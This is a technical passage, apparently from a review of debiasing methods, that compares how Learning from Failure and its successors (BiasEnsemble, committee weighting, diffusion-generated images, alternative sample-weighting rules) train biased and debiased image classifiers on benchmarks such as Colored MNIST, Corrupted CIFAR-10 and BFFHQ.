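| Colored MNIST | 50.34% | 49.90% | 74.01% |
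| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 22.72% | 25.15% | 41.37% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 20.71% | 22.90% | 41.29% |

When f_B is trained with cross-entropy instead of GCE, the entire gain over ordinary training disappears on Colored MNIST, and only about two of some twenty points remain on the two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10. The pattern is the same for accuracy on bias-conflicting examples, which on the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 is 14.24% with ordinary training, 17.21% with a cross-entropy f_B and 39.55% with GCE.

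The learning curves on Colored MNIST suggest why. Networks trained with cross-entropy and with GCE both soon classify all aligned samples correctly. On conflicting samples, the cross-entropy network reaches about 50% accuracy, while Nam and colleagues describe the GCE network as close to random guessing. Random guessing among ten digits would score 10%, and relying only on colour would score zero, so even the GCE-trained f_B may have learned a little about the digits.

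The ablation is good evidence that training f_B to the end with plain cross-entropy does not make it usable. Nam and colleagues tested only one value of q, 0.7, against plain cross-entropy, so the ablation doesn't establish whether GCE is the best replacement or 0.7 the best q. The images collected for plotting loss curves can also be used to test a new f_B. Its accuracy should be near 100% on the aligned images and near zero on the conflicting ones.

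### Other losses and early stopping

The reviewer who questioned GCE also asked why focal loss, another well-known modification of cross-entropy, would not work. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where γ is a positive hyperparameter. With γ = 2, the multiplier is 0.81 at p = 0.1 and 0.01 at p = 0.9. This emphasizes hard samples, while training f_B requires emphasizing easy ones.

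Reversing focal loss, so that the loss becomes p^q times the cross-entropy, can train the network in the wrong direction. The derivative with respect to p, the probability of the correct class, is −p^(q−1)(1 + q log p), which changes sign at p = e^(−1/q), or about 0.24 for q = 0.7. Below that point, gradient descent lowers p. With ten classes, every sample starts at about 0.1, so training would begin by making the correct labels less likely. A programmer who implements GCE as a weighted cross-entropy has to treat the weight p^q as a constant when differentiating, which gives exactly the gradient of GCE.

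Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated variant of the loss, which is constant whenever p is below a threshold, so those samples contribute no gradient. This would suit f_B in principle, but with their threshold of 0.5 and ten classes, nearly every sample starts below the threshold. They therefore trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset for 40 passes before discarding any samples, and an f_B trained for that long may already have fitted some conflicting samples.

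The same reviewer also suggested training f_B in the ordinary way and stopping early, before it learns the hard samples. Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, does roughly this. It trains a first network briefly, collects the samples it gets wrong, and repeats them more often when training a second. *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) lists results for both LfF and JTT. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting samples, LfF is ahead by 74.01% to 61.68%, but on BFFHQ, the dataset of young and old faces, JTT is ahead by 65.3% to 62.2%. JTT also weights the samples differently, so neither comparison isolates the effect of stopping early.

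The main difficulty is deciding when to stop training f_B, which must have learned the shortcut but not yet memorised the conflicting samples. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) point out that JTT relies on a validation set with bias labels to decide when to stop, which gives up the main advantage of doing without such labels. GCE makes the timing less critical but doesn't remove the problem.

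Early stopping is still used. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) presents BISE, a method that looks for an unbiased subnetwork inside an ordinarily trained model. When no bias labels are available, BISE trains a helper network for a single pass through CelebA and uses its predictions as substitute labels. The paper calls the results competitive with LfF, but it reports them for the three best random seeds, which favours BISE. The choice of a single pass comes from JTT, so the result does not show how to choose the stopping point on a new dataset.

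### A deeper network as the biased one

DeNetDM, by Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues, changes the depth of f_B, whereas the alternatives so far change how long it trains or which loss it minimises. The method trains a deep and a shallow branch together with plain cross-entropy. It sums the two branches' features and passes the result to one shared linear classifier, which amounts to multiplying the branches' class probabilities, as in the bias-only models of Clark and colleagues. Once one branch predicts the label from colour, training the other to do the same reduces the loss only slightly. The difference in depth is supposed to determine which branch learns which attribute.

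Their argument concerns the rank of an attribute, roughly the number of independent dimensions a network needs to represent it. They argue that each further layer preserves fewer dimensions, and that an attribute of rank r survives to depth d with probability proportional to r^(−d). Colour needs fewer dimensions than shape, so it should be more likely to survive in the deep branch. The proof is hard to rely on because the probability of survival increases with rank in one lemma and decreases with rank in the next.

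The experiments are much more convincing. One experiment on Colored MNIST, with 1% conflicting samples, paired a five-layer branch with a three-layer one. On test images, the deep branch correctly classified 99.92% of aligned samples and 1.92% of conflicting ones, which is close to pure reliance on colour. The shallow branch correctly classified 83.17% of the conflicting samples. When both branches had five layers, the separation became unreliable. Which branch relied on colour varied with the random initialization, and the first branch's accuracy on conflicting samples averaged 44.94% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 22.25 points.

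Depth seems to matter more here than size. In experiments where either branch could have more parameters, the deep branch always took the shortcut, and its accuracy on bias-conflicting images was between 2% and 12% across Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. ReBias makes its biased network the more restricted of the two, but the results are compatible because it does so by limiting each unit's receptive field.

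The shallow branch may be too simple for difficult images, so a second stage trains a third network of the desired size. This network learns alongside the frozen deep branch and also imitates the shallow one. It reached 85.22% unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST, 11 points above LfF.

DeNetDM's accuracy on bias-conflicting images varies with the depths of its two branches. It was 91.19% with branches of four and eight layers, 80.42% with six and seven, and 69.55% with six and eight. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues therefore tuned the branches on a small validation set with bias labels. The results depend on having these labels, although the training images need none. The researchers also expect the method to have trouble with several shortcuts at once, and acknowledge that its reliance on architecture may demand a lot of tuning.

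### Training only on synthetic aligned images

All the networks described so far train on the conflicting samples and can therefore memorise them. Ciranni and colleagues avoid this by training f_B only on synthetic images. They first train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images step by step, on the biased dataset with the class label as input. They argue that when at least 95% of a class has the same shortcut, the diffusion model will mostly produce images that have it too. They then generate 1,000 images per class and train f_B on these with ordinary cross-entropy.

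One version of the method uses this network as f_B in LfF. The trained f_B stays fixed, and its loss on each real image replaces the GCE network's loss when weighting samples for f_D. This version reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.56% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.00% for LfF. On BFFHQ, its accuracy on bias-conflicting images was 70.93%, compared with 62.97% for LfF.

These are large gains, but the biased network and its training schedule changed along with the images. The new f_B is DenseNet-121, a deep network pretrained on ImageNet photos, and it finishes training before f_D starts instead of training alongside it. A fair test of the synthetic images would train the same DenseNet on the real ones with GCE.

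Ciranni and colleagues also report that f_B's errors divide the training images into aligned and conflicting with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If these are plain accuracies, they are lower than the 95% and 99.5% that calling every image aligned would score. On BFFHQ, a 4% error rate would mean 768 wrongly sorted images, when only about 96 are conflicting. Final accuracy is better evidence for the method. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the method scored 83.87% and plain training 83.26%, which is some evidence that it does no harm when a dataset turns out to have no shortcut.

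The main drawback is computing time. Training the generator on the 19,200 images of BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, even at a reduced resolution of 64 × 64 pixels. Ciranni and colleagues also warn that image quality may suffer when the training set is very small. The number of synthetic images matters less, since 200 in total were enough for a worst-group accuracy of 90.03% on Waterbirds.

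Another setting is guidance strength, which controls how strongly the generator exaggerates the features associated with a class. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.07% without guidance, 91.56% at a strength of 1, and between 88% and 90% at higher strengths. The headline figure of 91.56% is the best result from the five values, and a user without bias labels could not have known which value to pick.

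The generator does not always exaggerate the shortcut, either. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained diffusion models fixed and varied only the sampling procedure, the algorithm and settings that turn noise into an image. On BFFHQ and other datasets, the images were more or less biased than the training data depending on these settings. Developers usually choose the settings for image quality and speed, so somebody has to inspect the synthetic images before training f_B on them. Ciranni and colleagues had two people check their images for the known bias and counted how often words appeared in automatic captions. The captions may help when the shortcut is unknown, because a word such as "water" that recurs in captions for one class of bird is a clue to what the generator has learned.

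## Weighting samples by relative difficulty

LfF uses f_B's losses to give each sample a weight in the training of f_D. Nam and colleagues call the weight the relative difficulty score and define it as

W(x) = CE(f_B(x), y) / (CE(f_B(x), y) + CE(f_D(x), y)).

The score lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 when the two networks have the same loss. Both terms are ordinary cross-entropies, although f_B trains with GCE.

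### The training loop

Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training samples at random.
2. Compute f_B's GCE on the batch and take one gradient step on f_B's parameters.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of each sample under both networks, and from these its score W.
4. Multiply each sample's cross-entropy under f_D by W, add up the products and take one gradient step on f_D's parameters.

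On Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues make 100 passes through the data in this way. f_B influences how f_D trains, but not the reverse.

Step 4 treats W as a constant, even though it depends on f_D's loss. If L_B and L_D are the two losses, the weighted loss is L_B·L_D/(L_B + L_D), and its derivative with respect to L_D is L_B²/(L_B + L_D)², which equals W². Letting the gradient pass through W therefore trains f_D with squared weights. This mistake is easy to miss because the loss value is the same either way.

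### A worked example

Suppose an aligned sample has a loss of 0.05 under f_B and 0.5 under f_D. Its score is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. A conflicting sample with losses of 4 and 1 has a score of 0.8. If 1% of the samples are conflicting, they contribute 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to the average weight, and the aligned samples contribute 0.99 × 0.09 ≈ 0.09. The conflicting samples therefore account for about 8% of the total weight.

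The conflicting samples' share of the total weight is eight times their share of the data, but still far from half. For the two groups to have equal total weight, a conflicting sample would need 99 times the weight of an aligned one. If W is 0.8 for the conflicting samples, this requires f_B's loss on an aligned sample to be about 1/120 of f_D's.

The weights change throughout training. The table follows one aligned and one conflicting sample through four stages, with invented but plausible losses.

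| Stage | Aligned: f_B, f_D losses | W | Conflicting: f_B, f_D losses | W | Conflicting share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, ten classes | 2.30, 2.30 | 0.50 | 2.30, 2.30 | 0.50 | 1% |
| f_B has learned the colour | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.09 | 4, 1 | 0.80 | 8% |
| f_B is nearly certain, f_D is learning digits | 0.001, 0.1 | 0.01 | 8, 0.3 | 0.96 | 50% |
| f_D fits aligned samples as closely as f_B | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.50 | 8, 0.1 | 0.99 | 2% |

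*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the early stages in the same way. All weights start near 0.5, so f_D can learn from every sample, and the weights of the two groups then diverge.

The last row shows that aligned samples can lose their low weights. When f_D's loss on them falls to the level of f_B's, their scores climb back to 0.5. This does little harm if f_D got there by recognising digits, because the gradients of those samples are tiny by then. If f_D got there by using colour, the higher weights reinforce the shortcut. GCE counteracts the rise in scores by continuing to push f_B towards certainty, which lowers the numerator. The variant of LfF by Ciranni and colleagues lacks this protection because its f_B is frozen, so the aligned scores can only rise as f_D's loss falls.

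When both losses are close to zero, W becomes the ratio of two very small numbers. Losses of 0.0001 and 0.0003 give 0.25, and swapping them gives 0.75, even though the difference between such small losses is meaningless. If both losses round to exactly zero, W is undefined, so an implementation needs a small constant in the denominator.

### Moving averages and class-wise normalisation

To stabilise training, Nam and colleagues compute W from a moving average of each sample's loss, with a decay of 0.7. If "decay" has its usual meaning, the new average is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the latest loss. This requires storing two numbers for every training sample, one per network.

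The moving average keeps a single unusual loss from changing the score much. If a random crop of the conflicting sample with losses of 4 and 1 lowers f_B's loss from 4 to 0.2 for one pass, the raw score drops from 0.8 to 0.17. With the moving average, f_B's term falls only to 2.86 and the score to 0.74.

Averaging also delays changes in the weights. If a sample's first recorded loss under f_B is 2.30 and every later one is 0.05, the average takes eleven passes to fall below 0.1.

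According to *Signal is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023), LfF uses a second stabiliser, which divides each averaged loss by the largest such loss in the sample's class, separately for each network. Nam and colleagues describe only the moving average in their paper, so anyone who implements LfF from the paper alone will leave out the normalisation. The README of their released code explains neither step.

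The normalisation can change the weights noticeably. Without it, the odds W/(1 − W) equal L_B/L_D. It multiplies these odds by M_D/M_B, where M_D and M_B are the largest losses in the class under the two networks. If M_B is 8 and M_D is 4, the scores in the worked example fall from 0.8 to 0.67 and from 0.09 to 0.05, and the conflicting samples' share of the weight rises from 8% to about 12%.

The division also removes any change of scale that affects a whole class. If f_D's losses for a class all shrink by the same factor, M_D shrinks by that factor too, and the scores don't change. But the maximum comes from a single sample, so one badly mislabelled image can set the scale for its class. Vandenhirtz and colleagues call the two steps "weight-distorting stability measures" and designed their own rule to avoid them.

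### Why the score uses both networks

One reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper asked why the method needs two networks instead of using one network's confidence as the weight. Weighting samples directly by f_B's loss could let a few samples with very large losses dominate a batch, because the loss has no upper limit. Do and colleagues point out that the relative difficulty ratio always stays between 0 and 1.

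The ratio also gives less weight to samples that are hard for both networks than to samples that are hard only for f_B. A sample with a loss of 4 under f_B gets a score of 0.8 if f_D's loss is 1, 0.5 if it is 4 and 0.33 if it is 8. Weighting by f_B's loss alone would give the sample the same weight in all three cases. The ratio therefore reduces the influence of samples that neither network can fit, such as illegible or mislabelled images, but also of conflicting samples that f_D has yet to learn. Boosting methods, by contrast, give more weight to whatever the current model gets wrong.

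The size of a sample's update also depends on the factor 1 − p_y, where p_y is now f_D's probability for the correct class. Multiplying the score by this factor gives about 0.51, 0.49 and 0.33 for the three samples just described. A conflicting sample that f_D has almost mastered, with a loss of 0.1, has a score of 0.98 but a product of only 0.09. The largest updates therefore come from conflicting samples that f_D has partly learned.

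*Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls a sample bias-neutral, meaning neither aligned nor conflicting, if it has no feature strongly linked to a label. Every sample in the standard benchmarks has such a feature, but by the paper's measure only 8% of samples do in COCO, a large collection of web images in which men are linked to skateboards, and 15% in COMPAS, a dataset of risk assessments for convicted criminals. On a neutral sample, f_B can lower its loss only by learning the target attribute or memorising the sample, so a high loss no longer indicates a conflict with the shortcut. The paper concludes that methods built on a biased network depend on shortcuts being unrealistically common in the benchmarks.

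### The comparison with RUBi's rule

RUBi, the method for visual question answering, changes the main model's scores with a mask and does not change the sample weights. Nam and colleagues compared the two approaches by replacing the weighting in LfF with RUBi's rule. The table gives unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST.

| Conflicting share | Ordinary training | LfF with RUBi's rule | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
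| 5% | 77.63% | 78.22% | 85.39% |
| 2% | 62.29% | 64.92% | 80.48% |
| 1% | 50.34% | 52.41% | 74.01% |
| 0.5% | 35.34% | 36.42% | 63.39% |

Weighting samples by relative difficulty improves on ordinary training by up to 28 points, while RUBi's rule improves on it by at most 2.6. Nam and colleagues conclude that reweighting or resampling is generally more effective than manipulating a model's predictions or scores.

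This claim generalises from one rule on one dataset. The paper includes the comparison because a reviewer asked how the new rule compared with those in five earlier lines of work. After the reply, the same reviewer regretted the absence of LearnedMixin, which they said has a much simpler rule and performs well, but did not hold this against the paper. Later results also count against the general claim. DeNetDM multiplies its two branches' predictions, and at a 1% share its shallow branch beat LfF on conflicting images by about nine points. The difference in depth contributed to that result, so it does not show which rule is better either.

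### Other weighting formulas

Vandenhirtz and colleagues weight each sample by (1 − p_B)^q, where p_B is f_B's probability for the correct class and q is 0.7. The factor comes from focal loss, but here it uses f_B's probability to weight the samples that train f_D. With q = 1, it would be the simple reweighting that Clark and colleagues tried as a baseline. The weight does not depend on f_D, so training f_D does not change it.

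They compared this rule with relative difficulty inside their own method, SiH, which also trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The focal rule did better in 11 of 12 settings across Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, and its results varied less between runs. With a 1% share of conflicting samples, it raised unbiased accuracy from 74.22% to 80.03% on Colored MNIST and from 31.64% to 35.17% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. This is the clearest evidence that W is not the best available score, though SiH's autoencoder limits how far the result applies to plain LfF. At the same share, plain LfF scored 39.39% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, higher than SiH with either rule.

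Neither rule helped when conflicting samples were common. When they made up 20% of Colored MNIST, ordinary training scored 94.92%, while SiH scored 85.24% with the focal rule and 80.15% with relative difficulty. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is probably no longer easier to learn than the digit in such data.

Do and colleagues derive a sample weight from probability theory. In biased data, the class attribute u depends heavily on the bias attribute b, and the probability p(u | b) enters the training loss as a factor. Dividing each sample's loss by p(u | b) cancels that factor. Statisticians use the same correction, called inverse probability weighting, to estimate causal effects from observational data. Without bias labels, p(u | b) is unknown, so they substitute p_B, the probability that the biased network f_B, trained with GCE, gives the correct class. They train f_B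 first, then fix each sample's weight at 1/p_B, capped at γ.

The limit γ sets the weight of many conflicting samples, because GCE makes f_B far more certain than the true frequencies warrant and 1/p_B overshoots. Do and colleagues reason that γ should be about 200 when 0.5% of samples are conflicting, because 0.995/0.005 is roughly 200. That ratio gives the conflicting samples and the rest equal total weight, but their formula actually requires a ratio of 1,791, since the 0.5% is spread over nine digits. On Colored MNIST, 200 gave the best accuracy on conflicting images among the values they tried, which ranged from 50 to a million. The reasoning did not hold on other datasets. The best limits were in the thousands for Corrupted CIFAR-10 at low conflicting shares, and 500 for a biased version of CelebA whether the share was 0.5% or 5%.

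With the same networks and augmentation, Do and colleagues' rule beat LfF by 87.54% to 77.81% on biased CelebA at a 0.5% share, but LfF led by 53.36% to 51.64% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a 1% share. The tuning favoured Do and colleagues' method, since they used its best settings for each dataset but mostly kept LfF's defaults apart from the learning rate.

They also found that fixed weights can slow training, because most of the updates come from aligned samples with tiny weights. To address this, they start with equal weights and gradually move to the final ones. LfF gets a similar effect from its initial scores of 0.5. In their best settings, the gradual start helped only on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

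*Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) introduced PGD, which changes how often each sample is drawn instead of weighting its loss. Do and colleagues explain that PGD sets this frequency by the size of the sample's gradient in the last layer of f_B. Aligned samples have gradients close to zero, so they may hardly appear in training. Do and colleagues consider this a possible reason for PGD's weaker results on some datasets.

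*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses a more recent rule. Despite the title, the method reweights samples. Its biased model receives only the second sentence of each pair, and each sample's weight is 1/(c^1.5 + ε), where ε is a small constant and c is the biased model's confidence, defined as the highest probability it gives to any class, correct or not. A sample that the biased model gets confidently wrong therefore receives as little weight as one it gets confidently right.

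The next table applies all five rules to the two samples from the worked example. It assumes that f_B puts nearly all of the conflicting sample's remaining probability on one wrong class. For PGD, it also assumes that the two samples' feature vectors have equal length.

| Rule | Aligned weight | Conflicting weight | Ratio | Conflicting share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative difficulty (LfF) | 0.09 | 0.80 | 8.8 | 8% |
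| (1 − p_B)^0.7 (Vandenhirtz and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.99 | 8.2 | 8% |
| Gradient size (PGD) | 0.05 | 1.39 | 27 | 21% |
| 1/p_B (Do and colleagues) | 1.05 | 54.6 | 52 | 34% |
| 1/c^1.5 (Mathew) | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1% |

Mathew's rule leaves the conflicting samples with slightly less than their original share, but it can still help by emphasising sentences on which the biased model has low confidence. On SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, accuracy was 89.30% without the weights and 89.10% with them, while agreement with the biased model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. That fall is hard to interpret because a perfect classifier would agree with the biased model exactly as often as the biased model is right, and Mathew gives two figures for this, 57.7% and 45.80%. The paper's example weights also do not follow from its formula, and Mathew labels the test of different exponents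 as simulated.

Stronger weights lower accuracy on aligned samples. Do and colleagues saw it fall steadily on test images as they raised γ. Another reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper noticed that f_D classified only about 60% of the aligned images in Corrupted CIFAR-10 correctly, and asked whether this trade-off was necessary. The published figures at a 1% share imply about 58%, compared with 99% for ordinary training. Some loss is unavoidable, because ordinary training reaches 99% by recognising the corruption. But a network trained on unbiased data scores 80%, so LfF loses more accuracy than removing the shortcut would explain.

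### When the network fits all its training data

A more basic limitation is that reweighting changes the outcome of training most clearly when a model must trade errors on some samples against errors on others. Large networks can fit every sample, so they don't face this trade-off.

For a linear classifier with two classes, a correctly classified sample with weight w and margin m (the amount by which the correct score exceeds the other) has a loss of about w·e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − log w)). A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. Once the classifier separates the training data, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the scores, so the margins grow without limit and the fixed 4.6 matters less and less. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that the boundary converges to the one with the widest margin, which depends only on where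 the samples lie, not on their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether deep networks behave similarly. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted the classes by ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of the test images on average, about as closely as networks that differed only in their random initialisation (78%).

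The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. For a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, it took more than 100 passes through the training data, when three or four are usual. An L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, preserved some of the effect, as did batch normalisation in a residual network, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights matter, although nobody chooses it for that purpose.

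*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that the effect of weighting fades as training continues. On linearly separable data, however, an L2 penalty made little difference after 10,000 passes. On photographs, even the early effect was too small to support firm conclusions.

Ordinary networks fit all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, and nothing in LfF prevents f_D from doing the same. Better weights don't remove the problem. As Do and colleagues recount, Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO, which uses the true group labels, did not improve the worst-group accuracy of large networks unless they were trained with stronger regularisation or early stopping.

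Yet reweighting works in many debiasing experiments. When Do and colleagues computed their weights from the true bias labels at a 0.5% conflicting share, accuracy on their version of Colored MNIST rose from 80.18% to 96.16%. They trained without an L2 penalty, but their 120 passes may be too few for the effect of weighting to vanish. Another possible explanation is that Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, which leaves the useful features much the same. Weighting conflicting samples instead affects whether colour or shape is more useful for reducing the loss early in training, when the network is forming its features. The theorem for linear classifiers assumes fixed features, so it does not rule this out. Much longer runs of LfF could help decide between these explanations, but Nam and colleagues never trained for more than 200 passes.

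Changing how often samples appear does not reliably avoid the limit. Using true bias labels on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where 0.5% of the training images conflicted with the bias, Do and colleagues obtained 36.50% accuracy by weighting samples and 31.02% by drawing conflicting samples more often. With more frequent drawing, accuracy rose quickly and then declined, which they attribute to the network seeing the same few images repeatedly. Byrd and Lipton found that removing samples from one class had a clear and lasting effect. The two results are compatible because repeating an image gives the network nothing new to fit, while removing one leaves it less to fit. But if 1% of Colored MNIST's 60,000 images conflict with the bias, balancing the dataset by removing images would leave only 1,200.

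## Replacing one biased network with several

LfF relies on a single network, f_B, to identify which samples conflict with the shortcut. Later work found that f_B's errors vary from run to run, and that it learns some of the target attribute even with GCE. To address these problems, LWBC and BiasEnsemble both train several biased networks, but they use those networks in nearly opposite ways.

### Two weaknesses of a single network

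Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, trained single biased classifiers on CelebA, with hair colour as the target and gender as the bias. They measured the share of each classifier's errors that were blond men, the group that conflicts most clearly with the shortcut. This share varied strongly with the learning rate, and by up to four percentage points between random initialisations at a fixed learning rate. Training time also matters, and Do and colleagues warn that fewer than about ten passes over the training data may not be enough.

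Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), who introduced BiasEnsemble in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, suggest why initialisation matters. They trained five biased networks on face photographs and used heatmaps to see which image regions each network relied on. One relied mainly on the lips, another on the hairstyle. Gender shows in many visual details, and each network had learned only some of them. A network that relies on lipstick may misclassify a young woman who isn't wearing any, even though young women are aligned samples in BFFHQ.

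Lee and colleagues tested how biased f_B is by comparing LfF's GCE-trained f_B with one trained using bias labels, on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ with 1% bias-conflicting samples. The GCE-trained network was more accurate on the unbiased test set, which is a defect because f_B is meant to be biased. With this network, the relative difficulty scores of aligned and conflicting samples were also closer together, and f_D was less accurate.

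On photographs, LfF's biased network, f_B, learns much more than the shortcut. A network that used only the shortcut would misclassify every conflicting test image in BFFHQ, but f_B classified 55.84% of them correctly at the end of training. It classified 36.3% correctly on Dogs & Cats, where the bias is the animal's colour, and 69.07% on BAR, a small set of photographs in which each human action nearly always has the same background.

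### How BiasEnsemble cleans the training set

Lee and colleagues regard the conflicting samples as noise in f_B's training set, and BiasEnsemble removes as many of them as it can find:

1. Train five networks with GCE from different random initialisations, for 500 iterations each. A full training run takes 50,000.
2. Let each network flag every training sample whose correct class it gives a probability below 0.99.
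3. Remove the samples that at least three of the five networks flag.
4. Train f_B on the remaining samples with ordinary cross-entropy. Train f_D on all samples, weighted by relative difficulty as in LfF.

f_B still computes a loss for the removed samples, since f_D's weights depend on it, but it never trains on them. It therefore can't memorise a removed conflicting image, and its loss on that image should stay high. This explains why f_B can do without GCE here. The five detectors still need it. Training them with ordinary cross-entropy lowered f_D's accuracy from 75.08% to 70.90% on BFFHQ and from 81.52% to 71.84% on Dogs & Cats.

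To test how much a perfect filter would help, Lee and colleagues removed known conflicting samples from f_B's training set by hand, and in some runs removed aligned samples too. f_D always trained on the full dataset, in which 1% of samples were conflicting. The table gives f_D's accuracy and the percentage of conflicting samples left in f_B's training set.

| Aligned samples kept | Conflicting samples kept | Conflicting share left | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
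|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 0.6% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.2% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.3% | 75.75% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.0% | 63.21% | 69.12% | 60.78% |

(For BFFHQ, Dogs & Cats and BAR, the test sets contain only conflicting images, so these figures are conflicting accuracies. All of them are the best test accuracy reached during a run, averaged over five runs, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use.)

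Removing 80% of the conflicting samples raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points. Removing 80% of the aligned samples as well reversed most of that gain on Colored MNIST and Dogs & Cats, and more than half on BFFHQ. Lee and colleagues conclude that f_B needs plenty of aligned samples to learn the shortcut. But removing aligned samples also raises the share of conflicting samples again, and accuracy follows that share closely on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ. Dogs & Cats is the only dataset where the smaller training set does clearly worse than its share of conflicting samples would suggest.

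### One detector against five

The automatic filter has to find the conflicting samples without labels. The next table compares LfF alone with LfF plus a filter of one or five detectors, again with 1% conflicting samples. The last two columns show how much of each group remains in f_B's training set.

| Dataset | LfF | One detector | Five detectors | Aligned kept (one / five) | Conflicting kept (one / five) |
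|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.81% | 79.51% | 81.17% | 84.10% / 99.96% | 4.64% / 1.42% |
| BFFHQ | 69.24% | 71.52% | 75.08% | 84.51% / 92.22% | 24.47% / 24.37% |
| Dogs & Cats | 71.72% | 76.98% | 81.52% | 85.89% / 88.60% | 12.00% / 9.50% |
| BAR | 70.16% | 71.63% | 73.36% | 97.24% / 98.39% | 60.00% / 51.42% |

Five detectors did better than one on every dataset, and accuracy usually varied less between runs. On Dogs & Cats, the standard deviation of f_D's accuracy fell from 6.63 to 1.13 points.

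The vote helps mostly by keeping aligned samples that a single detector would wrongly flag. On BFFHQ, a single detector misses about 24% of the conflicting images. If five detectors made these mistakes independently, a majority would miss only about 10%, but the measured figure is still 24%. The five networks therefore tend to miss the same conflicting images, perhaps because those images still contain some of the cues for the usual gender. Their mistakes on aligned images overlap less, so the vote corrects many of them.

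About half of the conflicting samples in BAR survive the filter, or roughly seven of the only 14 in the training set. A likely reason is that 500 iterations at a batch size of 64 amount to 18 passes through BAR's 1,775 training images but only about half a pass through Colored MNIST. The BAR networks also start from pretrained features, so they may have fitted some conflicting images before the filter is applied. Lee and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, which saves the user some tuning but does not adjust for dataset size.

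Keeping a sample only when all five detectors classify it as aligned removes more conflicting images than a majority vote, leaving just 5.71% of them in BAR and 2.29% in BFFHQ. The stricter rule also discards more than a third of the aligned images in both datasets, and f_D's accuracy drops to 71.84% on BAR and 70.00% on BFFHQ. Accuracy drops on BFFHQ even though the filtered set has a far lower share of conflicting images than with a majority vote, so that share alone can't explain how well f_B works. The discarded aligned images are the ones with weak or unusual cues, and an f_B that never trains on them may give them a high loss, which would raise their weight in f_D's training.

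Training all five networks alongside f_D and averaging their predictions, a more obvious approach, gave 66.73% on Colored MNIST, compared with 76.81% for LfF with a single f_B. It made almost no difference on BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats, and helped slightly on BAR. Lee and colleagues explain that each of the five networks gradually learns the target from the conflicting samples. Averaging usually makes predictions more accurate, but f_B is useful only while it misclassifies conflicting samples.

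Even BiasEnsemble's f_B does not rely only on the shortcut. It still correctly classified 37.96% of the conflicting test images in BFFHQ and 53.53% of those in BAR. Both figures are much lower than with plain LfF, but the BAR figure shows that a filter has limited effect when it leaves half the conflicting samples in the training data.

### How LWBC weights samples by committee

Kim and colleagues' Learning with Biased Committee (LWBC) weights each sample based on how many biased classifiers get it right, instead of filtering the data.

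All the classifiers use features from the same ResNet-18, a standard image network, which is first trained with BYOL and then frozen. BYOL is a self-supervised method that teaches a network to represent differently cropped and recoloured versions of an image similarly. This stage uses the same images as the classifiers but no class labels, so it can't learn the link between label and shortcut. The features still contain the shortcut, however, and a classifier trained on them in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.5% on CelebA.

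Each committee member, like f_D, is a small classifier with two fully connected layers on top of these features. The committee needs 40 members for CelebA. Each member gets its own random subset of the training data, drawn with replacement, and its own random initialisation. Most subsets contain few conflicting samples, so most members should learn the shortcut. The differences between subsets keep the members from making identical mistakes.

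The committee first trains alone for three to five passes through the data. After this warm-up, f_D trains on all samples with a weighted cross-entropy, where the weight of a sample x is

w(x) = 1 / (c(x) + α).

Here c(x) is the share of committee members that classify x correctly, and α is 0.02. The weight is 50 if no member is right, 1.9 if half are and 0.98 if all are. The first few correct members lower it the most. In a committee of 40, one correct member lowers it from 50 to 22, and a second lowers it to 14.

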